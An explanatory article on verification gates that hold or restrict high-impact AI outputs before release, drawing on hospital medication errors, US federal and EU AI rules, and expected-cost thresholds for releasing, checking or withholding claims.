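# Verification gates for high-impact AI claims: when to check or restrict an output before release

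## What a verification gate is and what it decides

A verification gate is a rule that withholds an AI system's output from the people who will act on it until it passes a stated check, or releases it only in restricted form. Gates matter when a system produces answers faster than people can check them and a few of those answers could do serious harm, such as a wrong drug dose or a face matched to the wrong name.

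Hospitals used verification gates long before they used AI. Many patients on the drug methotrexate should take it once a week, and taking it daily can kill them. PSQH's *Call to Action* describes a man who received methotrexate because of a mix-up between two medicines, took 2.5 mg a day as the label directed, and died less than a month later. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) therefore asks hospitals to put a "hard stop" on every order for daily oral methotrexate. The order cannot proceed until someone verifies that the patient has a cancer that warrants daily dosing. This gate is complete because it specifies which orders it covers, what must be checked, and what happens to an order in the meantime. Even so, the 2026 edition of ISMP's *Targeted Medication Safety Best Practices for Hospitals* still includes accidental daily dosing among the errors that continue to harm patients,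 twelve years after the list first appeared.

Writers on AI use several names for the same device, such as "quality gate" and "release gate". *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a guide to using AI agents in economic theory, uses "verification gates" to mean a checklist that every important claim must pass before a paper states it as established. The checks run from least to most demanding, so no further effort goes into a claim that fails early. Claims that have not passed every check go into a ledger of open questions and stay out of the paper.

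### The parts of a gate

Suppose a hospital's AI assistant answers 10,000 medication questions a week. (The hospital and all its figures are invented.) Many are trivial, such as whether a tablet comes in a smaller size, but some concern doses that could kill a patient.

An output is whatever the assistant sends in reply to one question. A claim is a statement in that output that can be right or wrong and that someone may act on. One output often contains several claims, and they rarely carry the same risk.

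A claim can also be wrong because the question did not contain enough information to support it. In *Can I Take Another Dose?*, Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026) collected 230 questions about over-the-counter painkillers. Their annotators marked 42 as ambiguous because a key fact was missing or the answer needed clinical judgement. One person asked whether to take another 500 mg of paracetamol without saying when they had taken the first dose. A confident "yes" would be wrong even if the person came to no harm.

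A claim is high-impact if acting on it is likely to significantly affect someone's safety, rights or access to resources (US federal policy has its own definition). The trigger is the condition that makes an output subject to the gate. In the hospital, the trigger might be that the output states a dose of any drug on the high-risk list.

The check itself tests the claim and returns a verdict. *VReAct* (2026), a design for verifying the work of AI agents, requires the verdict to come from a different component than the one that produced the output. Ordinary program code or a separate model qualifies, but asking the assistant "are you sure?" in the same conversation does not. *VReAct* also separates gates from guards, which control how a system runs, such as whether it stops after unreadable output. Guards don't evaluate correctness, so they can't protect against a wrong dose.

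### One answer, four actions

A nurse asks an AI assistant how to give methotrexate to a patient with rheumatoid arthritis. The assistant correctly replies that methotrexate is a standard treatment for the disease, but it also says the patient should take 10 mg by mouth every day, which could kill the patient.

The gate's software splits the output into its two claims and looks for the trigger. The second claim states a dose of a listed drug, so the gate applies. A program compares the dose with the hospital's dosing table and the patient's record, and finds daily dosing with no cancer diagnosis. The claim fails. Any gate has four possible actions at this point:

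1. Release. The nurse gets the whole answer. This would have been right if the assistant had given a correct weekly dose.
2. Restricted release. The nurse gets part of the answer, or a weaker or labelled form of it. Here that could be the sentence about standard treatment, with a note that a pharmacist must supply the dose.
3. Hold for a check. The answer waits until a pharmacist has looked at it.
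4. Refuse. The nurse gets no answer, and ideally the name of someone who can give one.

The gate must not release this output. The choice among the other options depends on how soon the nurse needs the dose and whether a pharmacist is available.

Published systems divide the options slightly differently. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) uses "promote", "manual review" and "block". The most severe test result determines the outcome, so a single failed test in blocking mode stops the output. Some failures, such as leaked personal data, block the output even if an operator has mistakenly set that test to observe only. *VERITYGATE* (2026) is built around restricted release. It checks each claim against structured evidence and sends the user only the claims that pass all four of its tests. This reduces the amount of fabricated content the user sees without changing how much the model fabricates.

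Designers can easily forget to plan for a check that returns nothing, for example because the dosing table is offline. *AGO AI Quality Gate* labels an output with no test results "not evaluable", but the nurse learns nothing from that label, so somebody has to decide in advance which of the four actions it leads to. *LabourCrew* (2026), a system that drafts opinions on labour law, handles a related failure cautiously. It looks for a threshold that keeps the expected rate of wrongly accepted claims under a chosen limit, and if it finds none, it rejects every claim, which engineers call failing closed.

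### False passes and false holds

A claim is either sound or wrong, and the gate either releases it or holds it. Suppose each of the hospital's 10,000 weekly answers contains one claim, and 200 of those claims are wrong. Suppose also that the gate holds nine in ten of the wrong claims and one in ten of the sound ones.

| | Released | Held |
|---|---|---|
| Sound claim | 8,820 (correct release) | 980 (false hold) |
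| Wrong claim | 20 (false pass) | 180 (correct hold) |

A gate makes a false pass when it releases a wrong claim, and a false hold when it stops or delays a sound one. Refusals and anything cut from a restricted release count as held. A wrong claim sent out with a warning label still counts as released, because a reader such as a nurse can still act on it.

So 20 wrong answers a week reach the wards, while the pharmacists review 1,160 held answers and find nothing wrong with about five in six.

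A gate can eliminate one kind of error by making more of the other. Kousar and colleagues told eight models to check dose, timing and missing information before answering. With this instruction, the share of prohibited doses that GPT-5.4-mini approved fell from 22.8% to zero, but the model answered only 30.9% of all questions correctly, less than the 32.2% it would have scored by answering yes every time. How many false holds are worth accepting to avoid one false pass depends on how much harm each causes.

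Sources use "false positive" in opposite senses, depending on whether they count the alarm or the acceptance as the "positive". Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, tested AI tools on the document work of regulated financial firms, including screening names against a reference list. There, a false positive is an innocent name wrongly flagged, "an operational cost", which corresponds to a false hold. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, call the acceptance of a wrong answer a type-I error, a statistical term for a false positive, which in this case corresponds to a false pass.

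Kiyani and colleagues use "incorrect rejection" only for sound answers that the system rejects outright. They count sound answers that wait for a resource-intensive check separately, as part of the frequency of such checks. "False hold" covers both groups of answers.

A gate's false-pass rate also depends on the denominator. Kiyani and colleagues divide false passes by the number of wrong answers, which for the hospital gives 20 out of 200, or 10%. Researchers on selective prediction, the study of systems that may decline to answer, usually divide by the number of released answers, which for the same gate gives 20 out of 8,840, or 0.23%.

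### Weak and strong checks, coverage, calibration

A weak check is a fallible test of a claim that takes few resources, while a strong check takes more resources and is treated by everybody as authoritative. In Kiyani and colleagues' method, a system accepts or rejects on the weak check's score when the score is decisive, and runs the strong check when it is not. In the hospital, the dosing-table program is the weak check and the pharmacist is the strong one. Strong checks also fail. Ahuja found that one of the study's own answer keys was wrong, so two models were losing marks for correct answers even though every layer of verification passed.

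Coverage is the share of outputs that the gate releases without the more intensive check, 88.4% in the table above. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) defines coverage as the probability that a system that may abstain gives an answer. A more selective system can have a lower error rate among the answers it gives, but it answers less often.

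Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the observed rate of being right. Of a thousand answers scored at 0.9, for example, about 900 should be correct. Calibration alone does not make a check useful. A program that scored every one of the hospital's answers at 0.98 would be perfectly calibrated but would not help find the 200 wrong ones. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) therefore treats learning an informative score, calibrating it, and applying a threshold as separate jobs. The threshold is the estimated chance of error at which the gate changes its action.

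### Approval, gating and monitoring

A verification gate works on one output at a time, before anyone acts on it. It comes between approval, the decision before launch that people may use a model for some purpose, and monitoring, which examines outputs after people have received them.

All three appear in Utah's trial of automatic prescription renewals. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* lets the company Doctronic use an AI system to renew routine prescriptions. According to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, doctors review the system's output in real time for the first 250 patients and retrospectively for the next 1,000. The real-time review is a gate, while the retrospective review is monitoring because the patient may already have taken the medication. Fortune (2026)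 instead reports that doctors review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication, which would put many more renewals through the gate.

Early results show why the distinction matters in practice. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that over the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The sample was small and the doctors were Doctronic's own. Still, they disagreed with the other 9%, and with monitoring alone those renewals would have gone out before a doctor reviewed them. The system also produced false holds. The head of Utah's AI office told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it had been overly cautious and often passed uncontroversial decisions to doctors.

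The European Union's AI Act likewise includes conformity assessment before launch, monitoring afterwards, and at least one true gate. *Article 14*, as the European Commission publishes it, bars users of remote biometric identification systems from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Police and border authorities are exempt where the rule is disproportionate under the law. The rule applies from 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

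A model that has passed its tests still needs a gate, partly because a test measures only how often the model is right. If the hospital's assistant scored 98% before launch, the hospital can expect 200 wrong answers a week but can't tell from the score which ones they will be. Whether an answer is right often depends on the patient, so a recommendation that suits one may be wrong for another. *RxEval* (2026), a test of medication recommendations, found that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro overlooked facts stated in the record, the kind of error in which a model recommends a drug despite a documented allergy.

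The rate also does not carry over between similar-looking tasks. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes performance as a landscape of competent "pockets" and error-prone "holes" whose positions users cannot see at first. Ahuja's results include one such hole. One openly available model averaged 0.927 across six kinds of document work, not far below the other three models, which averaged between 0.954 and 0.969. Despite that average, it scored 0.319 on reconciling account balances, while the others scored at least 0.917.

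Medical triage, the judgement of how urgently someone needs care, provides a similar case. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, the system never underrated the urgency of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, in 128 responses. It would therefore have passed an approval test built only from such cases. But it underrated the urgency of two less typical emergencies, a worsening asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes, 33 times, 28 of them in the asthma case. Its explanations of the asthma case mentioned the warning sign but then gave reasons to discount it.

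Newer models do better but still err more often where the danger is greater. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three of them on respiratory questions. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 4.7% of its responses overall and 8.0% of the high-risk ones, while Grok 4.1 did so in 13.3% and 22.0%. The high-risk percentages represent only four and eleven responses out of 50 per model, though all three models showed the same pattern.

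A regulator could require a separate test for each task, which would help but not prevent every error. It would have caught Ahuja's reconciliation failure, and Utah's trial has dropped several drugs from its eligible list over safety concerns. But testers have to know beforehand where one task ends and another begins, and few would have thought to test stroke and asthma separately. An assistant that was right 99.9% of the time would also still give the hospital ten wrong answers a week out of 10,000.

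## Deciding which outputs must pass the gate

Suppose a hospital's AI gives 10,000 answers a week. If a pharmacist needed three minutes to check each one, checking them all would take 500 hours, the work of more than twelve full-time staff. The hospital would therefore have to choose which answers to check before knowing which ones are wrong. Most official rules base this choice on the type of use. They cover AI that screens job applicants or helps diagnose patients, for example, and impose the same duties on the whole system regardless of the output.

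### The US federal trigger

Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, set out the fullest official trigger. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees US federal agencies, and officials usually call the memorandum by its number, M-25-21. Under it, AI is high-impact when its output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on at least one of six interests:

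1. privacy, civil rights and civil liberties
2. the chance to get schooling, a home, a job, credit, insurance or a place in other programs
3. the ability to obtain essential government services or resources
4. people's health and safety
5. public safety and critical infrastructure
6. strategic assets, such as valuable property and sensitive or classified information

A use has to meet both parts of this definition. AI that contributes to a decision about whether a family gets public housing is not high-impact unless its output is a principal basis for that decision. Vought does not define "principal basis", although the word "a" implies that a decision can have more than one.

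The memorandum also lists 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact:

| Area | Presumed high-impact uses |
|---|---|
| Physical safety | Safety-critical functions of infrastructure, emergency services, fire systems, food safety and traffic control; movements of robots and vehicles; attack or active defense that could injure people; work with hazardous chemicals or biological agents; design and testing of equipment whose failure would endanger people |
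| Health care | Medical functions of devices; diagnosis, risk assessment and treatment; allocation of care under public insurance; control of health-insurance costs |
| Security, policing and borders | Access to government facilities; sanctions and trade controls; law enforcement uses such as identifying suspects or forecasting crime; risk assessments of foreign nationals; picking people out by biometrics in public spaces |
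| Benefits and jobs | Applications and eligibility for critical federal services, loans and housing; federal hiring, pay, discipline and dismissal |
| Speech and language | Blocking or hiding protected speech; translation that is legally binding or directly informs a decision |

The memorandum requires seven safeguards for high-impact uses: testing before launch, an impact assessment, monitoring, training for operators, human oversight (with a fail-safe where practicable), a way to appeal, and a way to give feedback. Most of these are part of approving or monitoring a use, and none requires a check on every output before someone acts on it. The memorandum therefore establishes which uses need safeguards but leaves agencies to design the gate.

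An agency can avoid the safeguards through a determination, a waiver or a pilot. A determination removes the high-impact label. An official explains in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why a use on the list of presumed high-impact uses does not meet the definition, and the agency publishes a summary. A waiver keeps the label but lifts one or more safeguards. The chief AI officer must personally find, from a risk assessment of that system, that the safeguard would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", and must recertify the waiver every year. Pilots are exempt if they are small and short and the chief AI officer has certified them, but people affected should be able to opt out when possible, and the safeguards still apply where practicable.

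Agencies have relied far more on determinations than on waivers. The federal inventory for 2025 contains 3,611 AI uses at 56 agencies, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that agencies labelled 12% of uses high-impact and determined that another 110 on the presumed list were not high-impact. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found one waiver, at the Department of Energy, for a use that the department didn't classify as high-impact.

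Agencies also removed some high-impact labels around 3 April 2026, the deadline for them to apply the safeguards or stop using the AI. The Environmental Protection Agency relabelled a records system, and the Department of Energy relabelled two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The Department of Veterans Affairs moved four high-impact uses back to development or retired them. It therefore also no longer had to report on their safeguards, because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires such reports only for fully deployed high-impact uses.

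These moves may have been justified, but the Department of Health and Human Services labelled only two of its nearly 450 reported uses as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* The Department of Veterans Affairs labelled 59% of its uses that way. The health department removed an earlier "safety-impacting" label from a tool that extracts information about parents from notices on children separated from them at the border. It reasoned that extracting data is not a principal basis for any decision. But the tool also helps staff see whether a notice is complete, and if it wrongly marks one as complete, staff might not ask for the missing information.

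Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution called the principal-basis definition "extremely narrow" in an interview with FedScoop. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, said it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. That test is simpler, but it would also cover search tools and writing aids that play a small part in almost every decision. Vought acknowledges elsewhere in the memorandum that risk can arise even if AI "merely informs" a decision, so the trigger is narrower than the risk he describes.

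### What justifies a hiring decision?

*Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) applies the principal-basis test to federal hiring, one of the presumed high-impact uses. Scott Kupor directs the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, and issued the memo on 27 August 2026. It gives OPM's view, but agencies still make their own determinations.

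Kupor calls the test "functional, not formal". An agency must identify what actually justifies the decision in the documented workflow. If the justification comes from the AI's output, the use is high-impact even if a person formally approves the result. If an official reaches an independent judgement from the record, an output that only informed that judgement is not a principal basis for the decision.

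In résumé screening, for example, the AI finds the parts of an application that bear on the job's minimum qualifications and summarizes them, citing the original documents. An official then reads the whole package, compares it with the requirements, and justifies the decision from the documents. The official should be able to reach the same result from the documents themselves. Under these conditions, OPM considers the use generally not high-impact, though the agency must still document that determination.

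The exemption does not apply if officials in practice approve the AI's answers without reviewing the record. It also does not apply if an official rejects an applicant for reasons that restate the AI's, without checking them against the application. Similarly, if an official can't trace a score to the agency's scoring plan and the applicant's responses, the score is probably the principal basis for the decision, even if someone certifies it.

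On paper, this stops an agency from avoiding the rules merely because a human makes the final decision, and under OPM's model wording, the agency should revisit a determination if audits show that the review isn't working. But the memo was written to encourage adoption. OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, said it was meant to help "overly cautious" agencies, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that a tool could be exempt from the safeguards even if its summaries and recommendations of candidates had a large effect on who gets the job.

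An agency decides once whether a whole use of AI is high-impact, but some decisions within that use may get independent review while others don't. Suppose 600 people apply for a job, the AI ranks them, and an official reads the top 40 applications. The official's reading can justify the choice among those 40, but only the AI's ranking explains why the other 560 were rejected. Under Kupor's test, this use is high-impact. For the agency to avoid that label, the official would have to read all 600 applications. At ten minutes each, that would take 100 hours instead of less than seven, so the time saved comes from applications that get no independent review.

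The file also does not prove that the official decided independently of the AI, since an official can paraphrase the AI's reasoning and cite the right page. Kupor asks agencies to sample the AI's accuracy but prescribes no particular test of whether officials would have decided the same way without it. Unless agencies run such tests, they will probably exempt more uses from the safeguards than the memo's wording justifies.

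In September 2026, *AI interviews rolling out for some federal government hires, sources say* (CBS News, 2026) reported, citing officials, that AI would soon interview applicants to Tech Force, which recruits technology experts into two-year government posts. If hiring officials see only a score from the interview, that score would very likely be a principal basis for their decisions.

The memo contains one real verification gate. If AI reviews a file before a final job offer and raises a flag that would remove the candidate, staff must verify the flag against the source documents before acting on it. They also can't treat the absence of a flag as a substitute for a required certification. These conditions apply to individual outputs, mainly those that could keep someone from getting a job.

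### European law and developers' rules

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, also depends on how much a decision relies on a machine. It prohibits decisions about people "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects, unless the person consents or certain other conditions apply, such as necessity for a contract. Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* explains that the limit to solely automated decisions has long caused concern. Read literally, it would let an organization avoid the prohibition by having a person approve each result.

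The Court of Justice of the European Union made that harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA calculated how likely people were to meet their payment commitments and sent the scores to other companies. The court rejected its argument that only those companies made decisions. According to National Law Review, calculating a score counts as automated decision-making if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or end a contract.

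Like OPM's test, the ruling does not depend on who formally makes the decision. But it puts the duty on the organization that produces the score, and it starts from a prohibition, whereas M-25-21 allows high-impact uses that have safeguards. How strongly a company must draw on a score for the ruling to apply is open to argument, as is the meaning of "principal basis."

Article 22 may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed weakening it as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The digital rights group EDRi reports in *The Digital Omnibus* that member states' draft compromise dropped the proposal. However, negotiations on the GDPR were still under way in July 2026, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026).

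The EU's AI Act, like M-25-21, starts from a list of high-risk uses. The list covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, justice, and elections. AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as machinery, is also high-risk. A system with a listed use is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm because it only does a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, looks for departures from past decisions, or prepares material for an assessment. The company that provides the system decides whether it is exempt and must document that decision.

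The exemption never covers a listed system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their performance at work. An AI that ranks job applicants this way remains high-risk even if an official reads every application. This result is stricter than OPM's. According to Digital Policy Alert, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for listed uses to December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to August 2028.

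AI developers also set triggers in the terms their customers accept. Anthropic's September 2025 usage policy requires a qualified professional to review AI advice before a business gives it to consumers in fields including law, health care, insurance, finance, employment and housing. OpenAI's October 2025 policy prohibits tailored legal or medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional, and it prohibits automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review. Anthropic's rule is the closest to a verification gate because it holds each piece of advice until someone has reviewed it. However, developers can rarely see whether their customers comply.

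### Why the type of use is not enough

A trigger based on the type of use sends either all of an assistant's outputs through the gate or none of them. Pharmacists at the hospital would have to check the medication assistant's answers about pharmacy opening hours as well as its methotrexate doses, or check neither.

General-purpose assistants make the problem worse. In 2025, more than three-quarters of the largest federal agencies reported giving at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees, an OMB official said at an event covered by FedScoop. OMB lets agencies report many everyday uses together, such as summarizing long reports and searching agency information, unless a use is high-impact. But one employee may ask for a summary of a catering policy and another for one of a safety inspection, so neither label the Department of Energy gave Copilot could have been right for every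 answer it produced.

Triggers based on type of use are still useful because an agency can apply them before a system produces anything, and an auditor can check whether it did. They also prompt tests for harms that no single output reveals. A hiring tool that scores women slightly lower than equally qualified men may give a plausible reason for each score, and the pattern appears only when someone compares hundreds of them.

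### Triggers for single claims

A claim-level trigger depends on what would happen if a claim were wrong and someone acted on it. Five factors matter most.

Severity is the worst harm that could plausibly follow from a wrong output. Average harm is a poor guide because most wrong drug doses do little damage, but a few are fatal.

Reversibility depends partly on whether anyone would notice the error. An agency can reinstate an applicant it wrongly rejected, but only if someone discovers the mistake. Vought warns that risks can arise when nobody can readily tell that a decision was made, such as when an AI system "silently declines to take an action". A trigger should therefore cover statements that nothing is wrong or nothing was found, because such statements tend to end an inquiry.

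A moderate error can become serious if it affects many people. A wrong dose may harm one patient if it appears in a single reply, but dozens if it is copied into a ward's reference chart. Kupor applies similar reasoning to AI-drafted interview questions and scoring plans. The agency must validate them before officials use them, because they will be used on everyone who applies, even though no applicant is being judged when the AI writes them.

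Urgency makes it more important to check an output but leaves less time to do so. A nurse treating a patient in cardiac arrest has no time to notice an error, but may not have time to wait for a check either. Urgency should therefore affect how quickly the gate checks a claim more than whether the claim is checked.

Whether recipients can check an output depends on their knowledge, time and access to the evidence. A pharmacist with the patient's record open may recognize a dangerous dose that the patient would simply take. The ability to check should get less weight than it seems to deserve, because people who could check an answer often don't.

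Adding these factors into a score would allow several mild ones to outweigh a fatal one. A safer rule is to gate every claim that, if wrong, could kill or permanently injure someone or deprive them of their liberty or home. Claims that could do less severe but still significant harm also go through the gate if the harm would be hard to notice or undo, if it would affect many people, or if the recipient can't check the claim before acting. All other claims are released without going through the gate. This rule doesn't consider how likely a claim is to be wrong because the threshold accounts for that later.

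If this rule covered 2,000 of the hospital's 10,000 weekly answers, checking them by hand would take 100 hours, compared with 500 hours for all 10,000. That reduction depends on software recognizing the claims that matter. A program that looks for drug names and numbers would miss "carry on with the same amount as last week", a dose instruction that contains neither. An answer the software misses gets no check, so the gate should also cover answers that the software can't classify.

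### Six outputs classified

The following outputs are invented. The middle column assumes that a federal agency runs the first five systems and a private company runs the last.

| Output | Trigger by type of use (M-25-21) | Trigger by claim |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital assistant tells a nurse that the pharmacy closes at six | Covered, if the agency labels the whole assistant high-impact | No gate: an error costs a few minutes |
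| The same assistant tells the nurse how fast to infuse potassium chloride into a patient | Covered | Gate: too fast an infusion can stop the heart |
| A hiring tool tells a clerk to ask a selected candidate for a missing form | Generally not covered, in OPM's view | No gate: at worst the candidate sends the form twice |
| An office chatbot summarizes an inspection report for a building manager and says that the fire alarms have no faults | Probably not covered, if the agency treats it as everyday office use | Gate: a missed fault could kill people, and the manager may not read the full report |
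| A hiring tool summarizes a résumé for an official and makes no recommendation | Generally not covered, in OPM's view, if the official reads the whole application | Disputable |
| A public chatbot tells someone they can take another 500 mg of paracetamol | Not covered: no federal agency is involved | Disputable |

The case for releasing the résumé summary holds only for what the summary includes, because the official can use the application to correct mistakes there. If the summary includes a claim that the applicant managed a team of twelve, the official can follow a reference to the right page. But if it leaves out a job that would have qualified the applicant, there is no reference to follow, and neither the official nor the applicant may ever notice. It is therefore best to split the output. Statements about what the application contains can be released with their references, while any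 statement that a required qualification is missing should wait until someone has searched the full application for it.

The paracetamol answer is a harder case, but it should go through the gate. Too much paracetamol can cause fatal liver damage, many cold remedies also contain it, and the person will probably act on the answer at once. The case is harder because one more tablet is safe for most adults, the packet gives the limits, and a person in pain who gets no answer may guess. A pharmacist need not be involved at first. The chatbot can ask when the person took the last dose, how much they have had in the past 24 hours, whether they have taken any other medicines, and whether they have liver disease. If they don't know, the chatbot shouldn't tell them they can take another tablet.

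## Setting the threshold from the costs of error

A gate with only a trigger would treat a dose copied from the hospital's dosing table the same as one the assistant worked out from a garbled question, although the second is far more likely to be wrong. A designer sets a threshold that separates them by comparing the expected cost of each action, meaning its average cost over many similar claims.

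### Release, check or withhold

The comparison needs five quantities:

- p, the chance that the claim is wrong
- L, the loss if the gate releases a wrong claim
- c, the cost of a check, including the delay
- m, the share of wrong claims that the check misses
- W, the value lost if the gate withholds a sound claim

Suppose a claim has probability p of being wrong. Releasing it does harm L only if it is wrong, so the expected cost is pL. Checking it first has an expected cost of c + mpL, where c is the cost of the check and m is the probability that the check misses a wrong claim. Withholding it does harm W only if it is sound, so the expected cost is (1 − p)W. For simplicity, we assume that the check never blocks a sound claim.

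Suppose an output is wrong with probability p, and releasing a wrong output causes a loss L. A check costs c and misses an error with probability m, so it prevents an expected loss of (1 − m)pL. Checking therefore has a lower expected cost than releasing without a check when p exceeds c / ((1 − m)L). If withholding a correct output costs W, withholding has a lower expected cost than checking when p exceeds (W − c) / (mL + W).

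Suppose a gate loses 10,000 points on average for releasing a wrong dose, 20 for a pharmacist's check, and 200 for withholding a sound answer, and the pharmacist misses one wrong dose in five. The gate should release a claim if its chance of being wrong is below 20 / 8,000, or 0.25%. It should send the claim to the pharmacist if the chance is between 0.25% and 180 / 2,200, or about 8.2%, and withhold it if the chance is higher.

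| Chance that the claim is wrong | Cost of releasing | Cost of checking | Cost of withholding | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 22 | 199.8 | Release |
| 1% | 100 | 40 | 198 | Check |
| 20% | 2,000 | 420 | 160 | Withhold |

Kiyani and colleagues derive the same three zones for weak and strong checks. Withholding an answer can be better than having a pharmacist check it. If 20% of such answers are wrong and the pharmacist misses a fifth of those, 4% of the answers would be wrong doses that reach a patient. The average loss would be 400 points per answer, more than patients lose by getting no answer.

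The zones move when the costs or the quality of the check change:

| Change | Release below | Check between | Withhold above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25% | 0.25% and 8.2% | 8.2% |
| A wrong dose does ten times the harm (L = 100,000) | 0.025% | 0.025% and 0.89% | 0.89% |
| The check misses twice as many wrong doses (m = 0.4) | 0.33% | 0.33% and 4.3% | 4.3% |
| The check costs five times as much (c = 100) | 1.25% | 1.25% and 4.5% | 4.5% |

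If L is ten times larger, both boundaries fall to about a tenth of what they were. A claim with a 1% chance of being wrong, which used to go to the pharmacist, is now too dangerous to release even after a check.

If m, the share of wrong claims the check misses, doubles, the range of claims worth checking narrows at both ends. The check now catches too few errors to justify its cost on the safest claims in the old range, and it lets too many through on the riskiest. If the hospital's other costs stay the same, a check that misses more than about 90% of wrong claims is never worth running. The gate should then release claims with less than about a 2% chance of being wrong and withhold the rest.

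Delay has a similar effect because it is part of c. Once c exceeds about 157 points, no claim is worth checking. In an emergency, a nurse should therefore get an immediate answer or an immediate refusal, unless the hospital can provide a faster check.

Real checks also block some sound claims. If the pharmacist wrongly blocked 5% of them, the loss from checking would rise by up to 10 points per claim, and the checking zone would run from 0.37% to 7.8%.

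### Chow's rule and Elkan's costs

The reasoning behind these thresholds is much older than language models. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) studied machines that sort patterns into classes but may reject a pattern instead. Chow's rule rejects a pattern when even the most likely class is too likely to be wrong. For any given error rate, no other rule rejects fewer patterns.

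According to *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, a machine should abstain when the expected loss from answering exceeds the cost of rejecting. If the check is perfect (m = 0), this rule matches the boundary between releasing and checking, which is then c / L, or 0.2% for the hospital.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes. A hospital could similarly set one threshold for doses and another for drug interactions if its estimates of p were less reliable for one of them.

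*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) shows that when errors have different costs, the best action is the one with the lowest expected cost, even if that means acting on the less likely possibility. For example, a bank can rationally refuse a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate. For a gate that can only release or withhold, Elkan's formula implies withholding an answer when its probability of being wrong exceeds W / (L + W). This threshold is about 2% for the hospital, so the gate would withhold an answer that was 97% likely to be right.

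Elkan notes that costs can be measured in units other than money, such as wasted time or the severity of an illness, and that multiplying every cost by the same number changes no decision. The hospital therefore has to decide how bad a wrong dose is relative to a check, here 500 times as bad, but it doesn't need to put a dollar value on either.

All the costs need the same baseline. If the gate withholds an answer, the patient may go untreated whether the answer was sound or wrong. L should therefore include only the harm from acting on a wrong answer that exceeds the harm of going untreated. If the designer also counts the missed treatment in L, the gate will be too strict.

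### Why most held answers can be sound

Most of the answers that the hospital's gate held earlier were sound, and that can still be true with a better assistant and gate. Suppose only 1% of the assistant's 10,000 weekly answers are now wrong, and the gate holds 90% of those and 5% of the sound ones. It then holds 90 of the 100 wrong answers and releases the other 10. It also holds 495 of the 9,900 sound answers, so 495 of its 585 holds, or 85%, are false.

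The cause is the base rate, the share of all answers that are wrong. Sound answers outnumber wrong ones 99 to 1, so even if the gate wrongly holds only a small share of them, those false holds outnumber the correct ones. If the assistant improved again, so that only 0.1% of its answers were wrong, the gate would catch nine of the ten errors but still hold about 500 sound answers, making 98% of its holds false. Reviewers who almost never find an error may stop looking carefully, a familiar problem with drug alerts in hospitals.

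A threshold can be right even when a high share of its holds are false. In the 1% example, a held answer has a 15% chance of being wrong, well above the 8.2% at which withholding becomes the action with the lowest expected cost. A released answer has about a 0.1% chance of being wrong, which is below 0.25%, so releasing it is correct. Releasing all 10,000 answers would cost a million points a week. Withholding the 585 held answers reduces that to 199,000, of which 99,000 comes from false holds.

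Whether pharmacists should check the 585 answers depends on how many errors they would miss. If they missed one wrong answer in five, checking would bring the weekly cost to 291,700 points, which is worse than withholding all 585 answers. If they missed one in 20, the cost would fall to 156,700.

The base rate can also distort p. Developers may train an error detector on a set of claims of which half are wrong, so that it sees enough errors to learn from. Elkan gives a formula for converting its probabilities to a different base rate. If the detector gives a claim a 90% chance of being wrong, the odds are 9 to 1. The odds that an answer is wrong are even in the training set but 1 to 99 in the hospital, so the converted odds are 9 to 99, a chance of 8.3%. The conversion assumes that wrong claims in the hospital resemble those in the training set, and that sound claims in the hospital resemble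 the sound ones in the training set. Without the conversion, the gate would treat the claim as 90% likely to be wrong and withhold it, although at 8.3% checking and withholding cost nearly the same.

### Telling the model what errors cost

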